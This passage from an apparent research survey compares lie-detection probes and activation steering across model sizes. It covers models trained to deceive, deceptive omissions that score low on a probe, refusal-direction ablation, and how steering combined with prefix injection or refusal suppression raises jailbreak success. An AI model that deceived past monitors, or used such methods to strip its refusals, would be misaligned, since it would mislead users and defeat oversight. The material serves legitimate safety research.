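| Judge | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.96 |

The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions fail to detect denials of knowledge even when the model is prompted to lie, so their poor results on the trained gender models don't show that fine-tuning makes lies harder to detect. The Apollo probe was trained on factual statements, and a denial of knowledge is apparently too different from those.

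The Did-You-Lie probe does well on the prompted version and worse on the trained one. The team reasonably attributes the loss to fine-tuning, but the lack of a prompt may also contribute. When the follow-up question arrives, the prompted model still has the instruction to deny knowing the user's gender in its context and can draw on it. The probe may partly detect the influence of that text. If so, it would do worse on any lie without a written instruction, even if training had not changed how the model represents its own dishonesty.

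The comparison covers one kind of behaviour in one base model. For the other five behaviours, nobody has separated the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of the lie itself. The trained models are also more like prompted ones than a real case might be, because they learned by imitating a model that was following a prompt. Cooney and colleagues note that lies that emerge elsewhere in training could look quite different inside the model and be easier or harder to detect.

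### Lie detection during training, from 1 to 405 billion parameters

The widest comparison of model sizes in work on training and deception comes from FAR.AI. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) covers five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. The study used a lie detector to help decide what each model learned, then measured how often the trained model deceived undetected. This differs from training models to lie and then testing detectors on them.

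The problem they address is that the people or models who compare answers during training can be fooled. If a rater prefers a plausible lie to an awkward truth, training rewards the lie. Having experts check every answer would cost too much, so the protocol sends them only the suspicious ones:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations halfway up the model, using responses labelled truthful or deceptive.
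2. Run the probe on pairs of responses to the same question, one truthful and one deceptive, and flag any response that scores above a threshold.
3. Send flagged responses to a reliable but expensive rater, and the rest to a cheap one that is easily fooled.
4. Use the resulting preferences to train a reward model, which predicts the raters' scores, and then train the language model to score well on it.

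The raters are simulated. A truthful response gets a score of 1, a lie that the probe misses gets 2, and a lie that it flags gets −1. The chance that a pair's label favours the lie is

P(lie preferred) = e^(lie's score) / (e^(lie's score) + e^(truth's score))

which is about 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a flagged one. If the probe flags 99% of lies, then 0.99 × 12% + 0.01 × 73%, or about 12.5%, of the labels favour the lie. If it flags only 60%, the figure is about 36%. Most labels favour the truth in both cases, but the reward model can still learn that lies of the kind the probe misses tend to win.

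Training a model directly against a probe's score can weaken the probe, because the model may learn to keep the behaviour while the probe stops detecting it in the activations. To reduce this risk, Hollinsworth and colleagues used the probe only to label the data, so its score was never part of the reward. They also limited how far training could move the model's output probabilities from those of a reference model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence as in the refusal experiments. They held this divergence at about 0.15 for every model, which also made models of different sizes easier to compare. When they retrained the probe on the finished models' activations, the rates of undetected deception were about the same, which suggests that an outdated probe was not the main reason for the missed lies.

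When the probe flagged 99% of lies in the training data, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses in the 1B Llama to 14% in the 405B one. The downward trend in Llama was clear whenever the probe flagged at least 80% of lies, even without the 405B model, which the team trained with fewer repeats. At lower detection rates, the trend was only marginally significant. In Qwen3, it was clear when the probe flagged 90% or 99% of lies, but not when it flagged 70% or less.

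According to the team's analysis, the larger models ended up less deceptive because they were already less deceptive at the reference stage, after they had learned to imitate the preferred responses and before the final round of training. This made up for a change in the reward model, which represented the cheap rater's preference for undetected lies better at larger sizes and so should have increased deception. Better detection is probably not the main reason for the decline, since the probe's AUROC was above 0.98 at every size and had little room to improve.

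Some of the remaining 14% may also be errors in measurement. GPT-4o labelled which responses were deceptive, and its labels agreed with those of human raters 86% of the time. But some of the missed lies look real. In one test, an assistant helping an activist to organise a protest knew that her personal data had leaked to the company she was protesting against. Asked how the plans were going, one trained version of Llama 3.3 70B talked about police patrols and counter-protesters and left out the leak. The probe scored this reply 0.0009, lower than the 0.0043 it gave a reply that disclosed the leak. A more blatant reply, that everything was in a strong position, scored 1.0000. The probe seems to be much better at catching cheerful reassurance than omissions.

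The good results also depend on training the probe on the same kind of data that the model learns from. Hollinsworth and colleagues set thresholds to catch 90% of lies and found that probes trained on matching data wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest responses in Llama and 1.9% in Qwen. Probes trained on MASK, the benchmark of contradicted beliefs, flagged 3.7% in Llama and 43 to 67% in Qwen. At Qwen's rates, the expensive raters would have to check about half of all honest responses. With the threshold set to catch nearly all lies, a probe trained on text from other models also flagged more than half of the honest responses that the 8B Llama itself wrote.

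The FAR.AI result therefore doesn't show how well detectors catch trained lies at different model sizes. It measures how often the finished models deceive without being detected, which depends on each model's honesty as well as the quality of its probe. Cooney and colleagues compared 31 models using only prompted lies, and in June 2026 they said it was still open whether the upward trend they found extends to trained lies. The models they trained themselves all have 27 billion parameters. A test across sizes would need to train the same hidden behaviours into several sizes of one model family and check the models' beliefs at each size. The smallest models might not pass that check, since even at 27 billion parameters one of the 14 planned models didn't lie consistently.

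## Whether steering weakens as models grow

Steering could make a large model more honest, or less willing to help with an attack, but only if it still works at that size. Three studies have compared steering across model sizes, and their results conflict. Its effect weakened with size in Llama 2 and seemed to get slightly stronger in Pythia, a family of smaller models. In Qwen3, the effect appeared to grow with size, but this trend vanished when the researchers controlled for how strongly they steered each model and how they measured the result.

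### How researchers score a steering experiment

The usual method is contrastive activation addition, which Nina Rimsky and colleagues developed on Llama 2. It is a difference in means over matched pairs. Each pair consists of one question with two answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. The test uses new questions of the same form, and the score is the probability the model gives to the answer that shows the behaviour, counting only the two options:

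π = e^(z₊) / (e^(z₊) + e^(z₋))

Here z₊ and z₋ are the model's raw scores (logits) for the two answers. The steering effect is the change in π, averaged over the questions.

The effect of steering depends on the probability the model gave its answer before steering. Suppose the logits are 2 and 1, so the probability π of the first answer is 0.73. If steering raises the first logit to 3, π becomes 0.88, an effect of 0.15. If the logits were 5 and 1, the same increase of 1 would move π from 0.982 to 0.993, an effect of 0.011. The model with the higher initial probability looks about 13 times harder to steer, although steering changed its logits by the same amount.

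The result also depends on the layer and the coefficient α. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. For each behaviour, Raj built the directions from one set of questions and used a second set to try every layer with α at +1 and −1. Raj then tried nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at each of nine layers around the best one. In the final test, on a third set of questions, the effects ranked in almost the same order as on the second set, with a correlation of 0.945. Without a separate test set, the best result out of dozens of layers will tend to be partly luck, and large models have more layers to choose from.

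*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested steering on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. As the coefficient α increased, the behaviour usually became stronger at first, peaked at a low or moderate value, and then weakened as the answers became incoherent. The same coefficient can therefore be too low for one model and past the peak for another.

### Why the length of the activation matters

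Most transformer layers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before they read it. What counts is therefore the length of the added vector relative to the activation's own length:

c = ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖

Here v is the steering vector, h is the activation and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If v is perpendicular to h, steering turns the activation by an angle whose tangent is c.

Activation lengths vary widely across layers and models. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that they grow with depth in Gemma 2 2B, so the same coefficient has less effect in later layers. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, reports a typical length of about 430 at layer 10 of a Qwen model and about 50 in the other models it examined. It attributes the gap to storing Qwen's weights at 4-bit precision, but whatever the cause, the same coefficient produces a smaller relative change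 in a longer activation.

Suppose two imaginary models have these lengths and are equally steerable, meaning that the log-odds of the behaviour rise by 10c in both. The behaviour starts at a 50% probability in each model, and an experimenter adds a unit vector scaled by α = 7 to each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the activation | 50 | 430 |
| Fraction displaced, c | 0.14 | 0.016 |
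| Angle turned | 8.0° | 0.9° |
| Probability of the behaviour after steering | 80% | 54% |
| α needed to displace 0.14 | 7 | 60 |

Steering raises the probability by 30 percentage points in Model A and by 4 in Model B. The experimenter will conclude that steering weakens with size if B is the larger model, or that it strengthens with size if A is. Raising the steering coefficient α to 60 in Model B removes the difference, and *Rule vs. Consequence* used coefficients of 40 to 60 for its Qwen model.

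A simple remedy is to set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length, which *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does separately for every token:

h′ = h + c‖h‖r

With this formula, c = 0.1 means a push of one tenth of the activation's length at every layer and in every model.

### Llama 2: weaker steering in the larger models

In a short workshop paper, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied contrastive activation addition to the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They tested only refusal, using multiple-choice questions. A typical question is a request for help stealing money, with a refusal as one answer and a list of tips as the other. They added the vector at every token of a single layer, repeated this for each layer in turn, and recorded the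 largest change in the probability of the refusing answer.

The best layer was about 40% of the way up the network at all three sizes, and pushing away from refusal worked better than pushing towards it. The best layers for pushing each way were two apart in the 7B model, one apart in the 13B and the same in the 70B. The discussion section also warns of an "inversion effect between layers", which presumably means steering at some layers pushes the answer the wrong way, but the text doesn't identify those layers.

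The team summarised the decline with size in a formula, where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters, evidently in billions:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

The table shows what the formula gives for each model, along with the number of layers above the best one:

| Model | Layers in total | Layers above the best one | Peak effect from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | about 19 | 0.208 |
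| Llama 2 13B | 40 | about 24 | 0.091 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | about 48 | 0.081 |

Three model sizes are weak evidence for a scaling law. The published formula has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass through any three points that fall and level off, and its good fit is no evidence that its shape is right. A parabola in the logarithm of the parameter count passes through the same three points and predicts an effect of 0.98 for a model with a trillion parameters, where the published formula predicts 0.081. The parabola is implausible, but the data can't rule it out. The published formula also fails below about 2.3 billion parameters, where it predicts a change in probability of more than 1, which is impossible.

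Almost all of the decline happens between 7B and 13B. This fits poorly with the team's explanation that a larger model does more computation after the steered layer, which weakens the vector's effect. The number of layers after the best steering layer grows by only a quarter from 7B to 13B, yet the effect falls by more than half. From 13B to 70B, the number of layers doubles and the effect falls by only about a tenth.

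Greater confidence in larger models may also weaken steering. Ali and colleagues suggest that safety training has already pushed these models close to maximum refusal, which leaves more room to reduce refusal than to increase it. If the 13B and 70B models are surer of their answers than the 7B model, the same amount of steering would change their probabilities less. Activation vectors may be longer in the larger models, too. The team set the steering vector's length from the activation differences, not the residual stream, so the vector could displace a different fraction of the residual stream at each size.

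A large model might also resist steering. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B openly corrected itself mid-answer in 3.8% of steered responses, compared with less than 1% in four smaller models. The study couldn't separate the effect of size from that of training. Self-correction can't explain the Llama 2 result, because a one-letter answer leaves no room for it.

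### Pythia: more steerable concepts in the larger models

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested steering on five models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They belong to Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI released for studying how models change with size. Billa used 23 concepts that each have two one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "hot" and "cold". To steer towards one answer, Billa subtracted the mean activation on the other prompts from the mean activation on prompts with that answer, added the difference to the other prompts' activations, and measured how much more probable the answer became.

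| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable concepts, out of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average rise in the target word's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Correlation between the steerability measure and the steering effect | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The number of steerable concepts rises with model size up to 2.8 billion parameters and then levels off. Billa got these counts from the models' activations, not by steering. He applied the model's final step, which turns a vector into word probabilities, to the activations at each layer, and counted a concept as steerable if the right word ranked first for more than 10% of prompts at some layer. This measure predicts steering well in the larger models but poorly in the 160M one, which is the baseline for the comparison.

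The measure also depends on which prompts a model can answer correctly. In Gemma 2 2B, the right word ranked first for 47 to 95% of the prompts the model answered correctly, depending on the task, and for at most 17% of those it got wrong. Some of the rise from 5 to 9 concepts may be due to larger Pythia models answering more prompts correctly.

The direct measurements show less of a trend. Billa reports that the average effect is 3.4 times as large in the 6.9B model as in the 160M model, but it is already 0.038 in the 410M model. Without the smallest model, there is no clear trend. Billa used the difference vectors at their natural length, so the objection to the Llama 2 result also applies to these figures.

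His experiments also show why a comparison shouldn't use the same layer for every model and concept. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a "Paris" direction at the middle layer changed nothing, but adding it at layer 22 of 26 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris". For refusal in Llama 2, the best layer was below the middle. Billa also steered refusal, but only in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

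### The audit of Qwen3

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested whether a trend with model size holds under better controls. Their main experiment used the Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and concepts such as Paris, Einstein and freedom. For each concept, they averaged the activations over a few sentences about it and subtracted the average over ten neutral sentences.

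They first added the raw difference at a fixed layer with a fixed coefficient and measured the probability of the concept's first token. The effect grew with each increase in model size from 0.6B to 14B parameters. Taken alone, this result could suggest that steerability emerges with scale.

But the recipe didn't push the five models equally hard. The raw vector displaced between 0.12 and 0.27 of the residual stream's length, with no clean relation to model size. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation, that is a turn of about 7 degrees in one model and 15 in another. Wu and colleagues made three corrections:

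- They set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length.
- They measured the probability of the concept's words relative to those of a matched concept, such as Tokyo for Paris. To pass, the Paris direction had to favour Paris, the Tokyo direction had to favour Tokyo, and random directions had to do neither.
- They chose the layer and strength on some of the 24 concepts and tested them on the others.

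The table shows the share of concepts that passed, both at a fixed layer and strength and at the chosen ones. The last row is the average effect at the chosen settings, in natural-log units.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed layer and strength | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Chosen layer and strength | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Average effect | 9.4 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

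The fixed setting already scaled the steering strength to the activation's length, so this scaling alone did not make the models comparable. The fixed layer was two thirds of the way up the network, but all five models did best about 80% of the way up.

After all three corrections, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73, so Wu and colleagues found no significant trend. The trend also lost significance when they changed only the measurement and kept the raw vector and the fixed layer, so activation length can't fully explain the original trend. That makes sense, because a displacement that varies irregularly, regardless of model size, should add scatter to the results rather than a steady rise.

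That interval understates the uncertainty about the trend. Wu and colleagues computed it by resampling the concepts, which ignores the large differences between models, such as the drop in effect from 17.2 at 1.7B to 6.9 at 4B. A simple regression on the five averages in the table gives almost the same slope, but with an interval of about −3.7 to +4.3. The team's interval from a separate check with fewer prompts was similarly wide, from −2.87 to +4.05. A slope of +4 per doubling would add 18 to an average effect of 12 over the 4.5 doublings from 0.6B to 14B. The data are therefore compatible with a strong rise, a strong fall or no change, and the team describes its result as no detectable trend, not as evidence that there is none.

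Wu and colleagues also steered five larger models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and the effect was clearly above zero in all of them. The smallest effect, 4.5 in Llama 3.1 70B, means that the odds of the target words over the matched ones rose about 90-fold. The largest model had the smallest effect within Llama, Qwen3, Mistral and Phi, and the larger effect only in Gemma. This could be a real decline, but the search may also have missed the best settings for the largest models. For models of 24 billion parameters and above, the team tried only two layers and three strengths, none below half of the activation's length, and steering tends to work best at low or intermediate strengths.

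Even a perfect search with matched lengths wouldn't guarantee that steering is equally strong in different models. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered a Llama and a Qwen model towards simple word tasks and then tried other directions of the same length. In Llama, the right direction had an effect of 0.82 and the others at most 0.09. In Qwen, the right direction had an effect of 0.54, and three comparison directions had effects of 0.61 to 0.67, so most of the effect there was not specific to the right direction.

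The score also doesn't measure whether the model's text is still coherent. In Llama 3.1 8B, a Paris direction with c = 0.2 moved a story to a Parisian street, but at 0.35 the output was almost entirely the word "Parisian" repeated. A model in that state would still do well on a test that only compares the probabilities of Paris words and Tokyo words.

### Refusal, truth and honesty

Ablation has no coefficient, so the refusal results that used it need no correction for activation length, but they show no consistent trend with model size. Ablation worked about equally well in the 7B and 72B versions of the original Qwen, better in the larger Qwen 2.5 models and much worse in the larger Qwen3 models.

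Of the three studies, only the Llama 2 one compares how adding a direction affects refusal across model sizes, and the objections about activation length and confidence apply to it. The models' weights are public, so anyone could measure the activation lengths and repeat the sweep, adding vectors scaled to the same fraction of that length in each model. Billa counted steerable concepts in the Pythia models without adding a vector, so the count doesn't depend on activation length, but it also doesn't measure steering.

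The best-supported finding is that steering still works in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but it comes from tests on cities, people and animals and may not carry over to behaviours that matter for safety. In Qwen3 8B, the average effect was 20.4 for objects and 14.6 for cities, but only 7.5 for abstract concepts such as freedom and justice. Honesty is surely closer to these abstract concepts than to objects or cities.

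For truth, the main comparison is still Marks and Tegmark's, which used two sizes of Llama 2 and found that the choice of training data mattered at least as much as model size. For honesty, no published comparison appears to steer several sizes of one model family at matched strength.

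## Side effects of steering in larger models

Steering a model towards one behaviour usually has side effects, such as reduced general ability, refusals of harmless requests or other unintended changes. One large model also stopped partway through some steered answers and started again. These side effects don't grow consistently with model size. Removing the refusal direction lowers one benchmark score by a smaller amount in larger models, but steering towards unrelated traits disrupts safety behaviour more in larger Qwen models under attack. The largest model in any of these studies has 72 billion parameters, and few, if any, measurements exist for open models above 100 billion.

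### Benchmark scores after refusal ablation

The most complete figures come from Arditi and colleagues, who tested all 13 of their chat models before and after removing the refusal direction. To make the ablation permanent, they edited every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

Each column of W is a vector that the matrix can add to the residual stream, and the edit removes the part of each column that lies along the refusal direction r. The model can then never add anything along r, so the edit has exactly the same effect as ablating r at every layer and token.

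Five of the six benchmarks measure general ability: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC (science questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), and WinoGrande and a short version of HellaSwag (common sense). The sixth, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

| Model | Average change on the five general benchmarks | Change on TruthfulQA |
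|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | −0.4 | −4.6 |
| Qwen 7B | −1.1 | −3.7 |
| Qwen 14B | −0.8 | −2.5 |
| Qwen 72B | +0.2 | −1.4 |
| Yi 6B | −0.2 | −5.9 |
| Yi 34B | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.0 | −5.4 |
| Gemma 7B | +0.3 | −2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.9 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.3 | −2.3 |

Across all 13 models, the average loss on the general benchmarks was less than 0.4 points, and most individual changes were indistinguishable from noise. The main exceptions were Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU, and Yi 34B, which lost 1.4 on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande. Size doesn't explain Qwen 7B's loss on GSM8K, because the 1.8B and 14B Qwen models lost at most 1.0 point and the 72B model gained 0.8.

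Steering lowers every model's TruthfulQA score, and in all five families the drop gets smaller as model size increases. If size had no effect, all five families would show this order by chance about once in 1,150 times. The smallest drops are uncertain, since a score near 50% on 817 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Testing the steered and unsteered versions on the same questions makes the comparison more precise than that.

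The drop in TruthfulQA scores may not mean that the models lost knowledge. One question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B replied that there is no conclusive evidence that UFOs are alien ships. The ablated version suggested that governments might want to protect military secrets or avoid a panic. Ablation seems to weaken the model's tendency to contradict the user, which is close to refusal. Larger models' correct answers may depend less on this tendency, but nobody appears to have tested that.

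Most of these benchmarks ask the model to pick an answer, so they could miss damage to its writing. Arditi and colleagues also measured cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability the model gives to each token that comes next. They had each unmodified model answer 100 harmless requests, then measured the modified model's loss on those answers. They compared ablation with subtracting the whole difference in means at one layer, which removes refusal about as well as ablation does.

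In Llama 2 7B, ablation raised the loss from 0.118 to 0.126, and subtraction raised it to 0.460. The increase from subtraction lowers the probability of a typical token by about 29% (e^(−0.342) ≈ 0.71). In Llama 2 70B, subtraction lowered it by only 10%. The increase in loss from subtraction also shrinks with model size in Gemma and Llama 3. In Qwen, however, it is nearly the same at 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, and in Yi it is slightly greater at 34 billion than at 6 billion.

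Across the 13 models, subtracting the refusal direction raised the loss by about 7 to 43 times as much as ablating it did, because subtraction also shifts harmless requests. If harmful requests sit at 2 along the direction and harmless ones at 0, ablation moves the harmful ones to 0 and leaves the harmless ones in place. Subtracting 2 also moves the harmful ones to 0, but it pushes the harmless ones to −2, where the model's activations normally never go.

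Ablation may have small side effects only in the chat models of 2023 and 2024. In Winninger's experiments, ablation lowered the general-knowledge score of Qwen3 14B, and it noticeably damaged the four reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied. None of those models has more than 20 billion parameters, so the damage is more likely due to their training than their size.

### What adding a vector costs

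Steering a model by adding a vector has side effects that depend on the strength, so any measurement needs a rule for choosing it. When steering the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters described earlier, Raj accepted only strengths that lowered accuracy on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag by no more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. On new questions, only 37.5% of the strengths selected under the 1-point limit still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% for the 3-point limit and 76.8% for the 5-point limit.

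The low figure for the 1-point budget may be partly noise, because Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy to stay within the budget. Suppose steering changes 4% of a model's answers on a 1,500-question test, half of them from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Accuracy is unchanged, but the interval extends just over 1 point below zero, so that steering strength exceeds the budget. The 3-point budget gives a better idea of how much accuracy steering actually loses. Strengths that passed could still damage abilities outside the three benchmarks, and the steering did not always carry over from multiple-choice questions to free-form answers.

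Bas and Novak had a language model rate the answers of a steered Llama 3.1 8B from 0 to 100. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models given a written instruction instead. Coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for the instructed models. Both scores fell steadily as the steering coefficient rose. The averages include coefficients well past the point where the target behaviour peaked, so they probably overstate the loss in quality at a sensible setting.

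There is less evidence for larger models. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested activation capping, which limits how far an activation can move along a direction, as a defence against jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Capping along the main axis on which such characters differ lowered average performance on four benchmarks in both Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The loss was larger in Qwen, the smaller model, but the two models come from different developers, so size may not explain the difference.

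### Truthful answers that contain less information

Steering can also improve one quality of an answer at the expense of another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, tried to make models more truthful on TruthfulQA. They sorted the training questions into clusters, built a steering vector for each, and added the vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads. A probe estimated how truthful each activation already was, as a number p between 0 and 1, and the steering strength followed

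strength = α(1 − p + β)

so less truthful activations got a larger push. The constants α and β set the overall strength.

An answer like "I have no comment" contains no false statement, so it counts as truthful, but it tells the user nothing. As the models grew, steering produced such answers more often, and the team concluded that steering does not scale well beyond 7 billion parameters. Their remedy was few-shot prompting, which puts some example questions and answers in the prompt. With those examples in place, they steered four sizes of the original LLaMA. The table gives percentages before and after steering:

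| Model | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Implied informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 43.2 → 54.2 | 39.5 → 46.6 | 91 → 86 |
| LLaMA 13B | 51.3 → 67.0 | 43.4 → 46.0 | 85 → 69 |
| LLaMA 33B | 52.0 → 65.2 | 42.8 → 49.6 | 82 → 76 |
| LLaMA 65B | 58.1 → 72.3 | 48.8 → 50.4 | 84 → 70 |

The last column is the combined score divided by the truthful score. Steering made every model more truthful, by 11 to 16 points. The combined score also rose at every size, but by 7.1 points at 7B and only 1.6 at 65B, because the larger model's answers lost more information. The examples therefore reduce the problem but don't solve it. The combined gain did not shrink steadily with size, since the 33B model gained almost as much as the 7B model.

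These are base models from 2023, and a chat model behaved differently. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, steering without examples in the prompt raised truthfulness from 61.8% to 73.3% and the combined score from 48.6% to 65.5%, so implied informativeness rose from 79% to 89%. Wang and colleagues did not repeat this test on larger chat models.

The automatic judge may also have overrated the truthfulness of steered answers. It rated 58.0% of the steered LLaMA 7B's answers as truthful, while human raters rated 47.9% as truthful. For the unsteered model, the two figures were almost the same, at 24.0% and 23.4%.

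### Accidental changes to refusal

A steering vector for a trait unrelated to refusal can make a model easier to jailbreak. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. They then sent the models 100 harmful requests, either alone or with one of two simple attacks. Prefix injection makes the model start its reply with a given sentence, and refusal suppression forbids apologies and disclaimers.

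In the most striking case, Qwen 2.5 14B complied with 4% of harmful requests without steering and 42% when steered towards self-awareness. Most vectors had much smaller effects without an attack. The table shows the average change in the attack success rate in the four Qwen 2.5 models, in percentage points and ignoring its sign:

| Qwen 2.5 model | No attack | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
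|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

The team concludes that larger models are more susceptible. This holds under refusal suppression, but under prefix injection the effect falls from 14B to 32B, and without an attack it doesn't grow with model size. Some of the growth may arise because the larger models complied less often before steering, which left more room for compliance to rise.

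Much of the variation in how steering vectors affect attacks follows their cosine similarity with the refusal direction. Vectors that point away from it made attacks succeed more often, and vectors that point along it made them succeed less often. In every model except the 3B one, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation in the effect under prefix injection. Compared with a perpendicular vector, a vector with a cosine of −0.1 would raise the success rate by about 13 points per unit of steering strength in Qwen 2.5 7B and 19 points in the 32B model. The increase would be only about 4 points in Llama 2 7B, so the two 7B models differ more than the two Qwen models do. The team didn't scale its vectors to each model's activation length, which could account for part of the difference between models.

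Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the steering vectors, but this reduced the average change in attack success by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. The cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction is therefore much more useful for predicting the damage than for explaining it. Their possible explanations are that refusal depends on several directions, as the concept cones suggest, and that later layers rebuild the removed component. Both could be true.

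For behaviours other than refusal, similarity between directions is a poor predictor of side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models. Side effects were widespread, but cosine similarity explained at most 23% of them. Many were also asymmetric, so that steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't predict such a difference.

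### Refusal of harmless requests

Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses when an activation's component along the direction exceeds 1. Harmless requests average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the model refuses about 2% of them. If a jailbreak lowers a harmful request's component to 0.5, adding 0.6 to every component is enough to make the model refuse that request, but it also makes the model refuse about 21% of harmless ones. Adding 1 would give a safer margin, but the model would then refuse half of the harmless requests.

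Two studies of defences against harmful requests found the same problem in practice. *PatchBench* (2026) includes unconditional refusal steering as a control, with a strength chosen to increase refusals while limiting the damage to response quality. The method made models refuse many harmful prompts but noticeably worsened their performance on benign ones. *AlphaSteer* (2025) argues that the trade-off makes simple refusal steering unusable in deployed systems. Its alternative computes the steering vector from the activation itself:

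s = Δh

The method learns a matrix Δ whose output is nearly zero for harmless prompts and approximately the refusal vector for harmful ones. The side effects then depend on how well the matrix separates the two kinds of prompt. A harmless request unlike those in the training data could still trigger the full refusal vector.

Choosing a different refusal direction doesn't avoid the trade-off, which was nearly the same for all 11 directions that Joad and colleagues compared. Arditi and colleagues found over-refusal at every model size they tested, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Steering that doesn't target refusal can also affect over-refusal. In the Qwen models that Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested, steering against LGBTQ rights sharply raised refusals of benign prompts, while steering towards self-awareness lowered them. There appears to be no published comparison of over-refusal across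 model sizes at matched steering strength, so it's unclear whether larger models separate harmless from harmful requests well enough to reduce it.

### Models that correct themselves

McKenzie and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes recovered from steering while they were still applying it. They asked five models to explain things, such as how to calculate a probability, and pushed the models' activations towards an unrelated feature from a sparse autoencoder. In one case, the feature concerned body positions. The 70B model started writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well.

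A second language model split each answer at explicit restarts like this one and scored every attempt from 0 to 100. In the 70B model, 7.4% of the steered answers contained a restart, and in about half of those the last attempt was better than the first, which gives the 3.8% rate of successful self-correction from the previous section. The four smaller models that stayed below 1% were Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The team checked several other explanations for the result:

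- Without steering, the models produced no restarts in 7,892 answers, so the behaviour isn't a habit that these prompts bring out.
- Four other judge models agreed that the 70B model corrected itself most often.
- Steering vectors built from Wikipedia articles, without a sparse autoencoder, gave a rate of 3.6%.
- Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the rate to 2.8%, while switching off random features of similar activity left it at about 4%.

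A further control tested whether the model detects the steering or only responds to its own text. The team took the off-topic openings of steered answers and had the same model continue them without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these corrections succeeded. On the same prompts, the steered model restarted in 2 to 3% of cases, and about half of its corrections succeeded. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and steering makes the correction harder.

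It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Steered continuations scored 8.7 with no preceding text, 30.4 after a normal on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text in the context accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from a process inside the model that counteracts the steering.

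The rate of self-correction depends heavily on the set-up. Weak steering leaves nothing to correct, and very strong steering makes the text too incoherent for the model to recover. The team therefore tuned the strength for each feature so that first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. The prompt matters even more. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the 70B model's rate of successful self-correction from 3.8% to 14.8%. The instruction had a larger effect in larger models.

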